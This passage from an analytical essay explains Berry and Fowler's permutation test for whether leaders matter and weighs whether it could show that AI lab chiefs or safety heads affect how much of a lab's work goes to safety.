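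The shuffling is necessary because r² is misleading by itself. The terms of American mayors "explained" 61 percent of the variation in their cities' employment, but when Berry and Fowler shuffled the mayors at random, the terms still explained 61 percent on average. Employment differs between cities and changes slowly, so almost any way of dividing the years into blocks will fit it fairly well.

For the same reason, the shuffle has to keep each tenure whole. Shuffling single years would break up the slow drift in the shuffled data but not the real data, so the real leaders would seem to matter even if they didn't.

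Berry and Fowler's smallest example has two leaders and three periods. Suppose a lab's safety share is 5 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. Leader A serves for the first two years and leader B for the third.

| Order | Year 1 (5%) | Year 2 (4%) | Year 3 (1%) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | A | A | B | 94% |
| Shuffled | B | A | A | 48% |

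The real order fits much better, but there are only two possible orders, and the real one would be the better of the two half the time by chance, so the p-value is 0.5. If the share had fallen steadily, from 5 to 4 to 3, both orders would have explained 75 percent, and the test would correctly have shown no sign that the leaders differed.

If there is a fourth year, so that each leader serves for two, swapping the leaders still splits the data into the first two years and the last two. The average for each period stays the same, and so does r². Leaders with equal tenures therefore provide no information for the test, however different their records.

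### Politicians, chief executives and coaches

Berry and Fowler found strong evidence that national leaders affect economic growth. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained more of the variation in growth within countries than the real order, and differences between leaders accounted for about 24 percent of that variation. The effect appeared in autocracies and in countries that had changed their system of government, but not in lasting democracies. Governors of American states accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in federal aid and in property crime. Mayors had no detectable effect on any outcome tested.

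In a study of the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies, only one of nine outcomes was significant, the amount of cash the company held. If chief executives affected none of the outcomes and the nine tests were independent, there would still be a 37 percent chance of at least one significant result. Several of the outcomes, including investment and advertising, are spending decisions, so this gives some reason to doubt that a new leader will visibly change a lab's safety budget. But like Jones and Olken's test, this method can't detect the influence of leaders who are all alike.

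Coaches had the largest effects, explaining an estimated 20 to 30 percent of the variation in their teams' success (Berry and Fowler, *How Much Do Coaches Matter*). Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, applied the method to historical leaders. They found no substantial effect of European monarchs and ministers on economic growth, but robust evidence that Roman emperors affected the empire's borders.

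All these studies had far more data than AI labs can provide. Even so, in simulations based on their own datasets, Berry and Fowler could not reliably detect leader effects that explained 5 percent of the variation, though in most settings they could detect effects that explained 15 percent. With six labs, a result that isn't statistically significant would be almost no evidence about whether leaders matter.

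### Why the method can't judge one leader

A significant result shows that some leaders differ from others, but not which ones. Berry and Fowler warn that individual records are very hard to judge, giving an example from American football. In 1945, Adam Walsh had the best first season of any coach in the professional league's history. Berry and Fowler simulated leagues in which coaches made no difference, and in 62 percent of them at least one coach started as well as Walsh. From the first four seasons alone, they could not show that any coach was better than average.

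Walsh should be compared with the luckiest of many coaches, because he attracts attention only for being at the top of the list. The same applies to the lab leader who oversaw the steepest fall in safety staff, since some leader has to have the steepest fall even if none of them made any difference. Alexandr Wang's record at Meta is also shorter than four football seasons.

### When results decide who stays

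The method assumes that a lab's results don't influence how long its leader lasts. If they do, the method can find effects that don't exist. Berry and Fowler show this with a model in which leaders make no difference, anyone with a bad first term loses the job, and nobody serves more than two terms.

Suppose four terms in five are good. Every bad first term is a one-term tenure, which its leader's average fits perfectly. Shuffling moves many of the bad terms into two-term tenures, where the averages fit worse. The unexplained variance is 0.044 in the real data and 0.071 after shuffling, so leaders falsely appear to matter. If only one term in five is good, the bias reverses (0.067 in the real data and 0.027 after shuffling), and the test tends to miss real effects.

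The bias was small in the settings they studied. Even in football, where a good season roughly halves a coach's risk of being replaced, the bias hardly raised the rate of false alarms.

Berry and Fowler checked whether last year's results predicted this year's turnover, but that check could miss a commercial shock that removes a lab's leader and shrinks its safety team in the same quarter. The fall in team size would then coincide exactly with the start of the new tenure, and few shuffles would fit as well, so the test could attribute the shock's effect to the new leader. Researchers can't avoid this problem by using only exogenous departures, because labs have had too few of them.

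### How many labs have changed leaders?

Shuffling doesn't change the r² of a lab that has had only one leader. Here are the six labs discussed so far, counting from ChatGPT's launch or the lab's founding, whichever came later.

| Lab | Who has run it | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, apart from five days in 2023 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 1 |
| xAI | Elon Musk | 1 |
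| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, then Koray Kavukcuoglu from August 2026 | 2 |
| Meta's AI division | Arguably Chris Cox, then Alexandr Wang from June 2025 | 2 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Daniel Gross, then Ilya Sutskever from June 2025 | 2 |

Three labs with two possible orders each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. Safe Superintelligence probably has to be excluded, because nearly all its work could count as safety. That leaves four combinations and raises the smallest possible p-value to 0.25.

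The number of usable labs falls to zero if the leader who matters is the head of the parent company, because neither Google nor Meta has changed leaders at that level.

Kavukcuoglu's tenure is also very short. With quarterly figures, his first full quarter ends in December 2026. Shuffling would assign him the first quarter of the data instead of the last, so for Google DeepMind the test only shows which of those two quarters is further from the rest.

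### Using research heads or safety heads

Posts below the top job change hands more often. If a single lab has had four safety heads, all with tenures of different lengths, there are 24 possible orders, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04. Three labs with three heads each have 216 combinations of orders. A test on these posts could therefore give a significant result even with few labs.

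Including safety heads and research heads would change what the test measures. A chief executive can set the safety budget, while a safety head usually has to ask for it. A difference between safety heads might show that some argue better or that chief executives trust them more. It would not show what happens when the person with the final say is more worried about catastrophe. Research heads are in between, since some decide which teams get chips.

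Safety heads are also the leaders most likely to violate the assumption about turnover. If a shortage of chips helps drive one out, as may have happened with Jan Leike at OpenAI, a researcher using the test could mistake the shortage's effects for the leader's. Labs also keep abolishing these posts, so the researcher would have to decide who, if anyone, succeeded Leike. They must settle this, and which post to study, before seeing the results, because trying several versions and reporting the best one makes the p-value meaningless.

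People who move between labs could help separate a leader's effect from a lab's circumstances. Berry and Fowler mention a study of Chinese mayors by Yao and Zhang, who used the fact that the same person often runs several cities in turn. Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. If safety work grew wherever a particular person went, the growth would be harder to attribute to conditions at one lab, though people also choose to join labs that are about to expand the kind of work they do.

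### Adding beliefs to the test

None of these tests uses leaders' beliefs, but Berry and Fowler's analysis of governors suggests a way to include them. They removed the average difference between Democrats and Republicans and reran the test. The effects of governors barely changed, so party could not explain them. A researcher could likewise remove the part of the safety share that leaders' stated beliefs predict. If the differences between leaders then mostly disappeared, beliefs, or something correlated with them, would be the likely explanation. This approach requires a detectable leader effect.

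In a simpler test, the researcher would record in advance whether each new leader was more or less worried than the old one, then count how often the safety share moved in the predicted direction relative to comparison labs. If beliefs had no effect, each transition would be like a coin toss, and five correct predictions out of five would have a p-value of 1/32, or 0.03. So far, only two transitions come close to having a clear difference in beliefs: the replacement of most of OpenAI's board in 2023 and Wang's arrival at Meta. Two correct predictions out of two would have a p-value of 0.25. Transitions under the same market pressures also aren't independent, so the true p-value would probably be higher.
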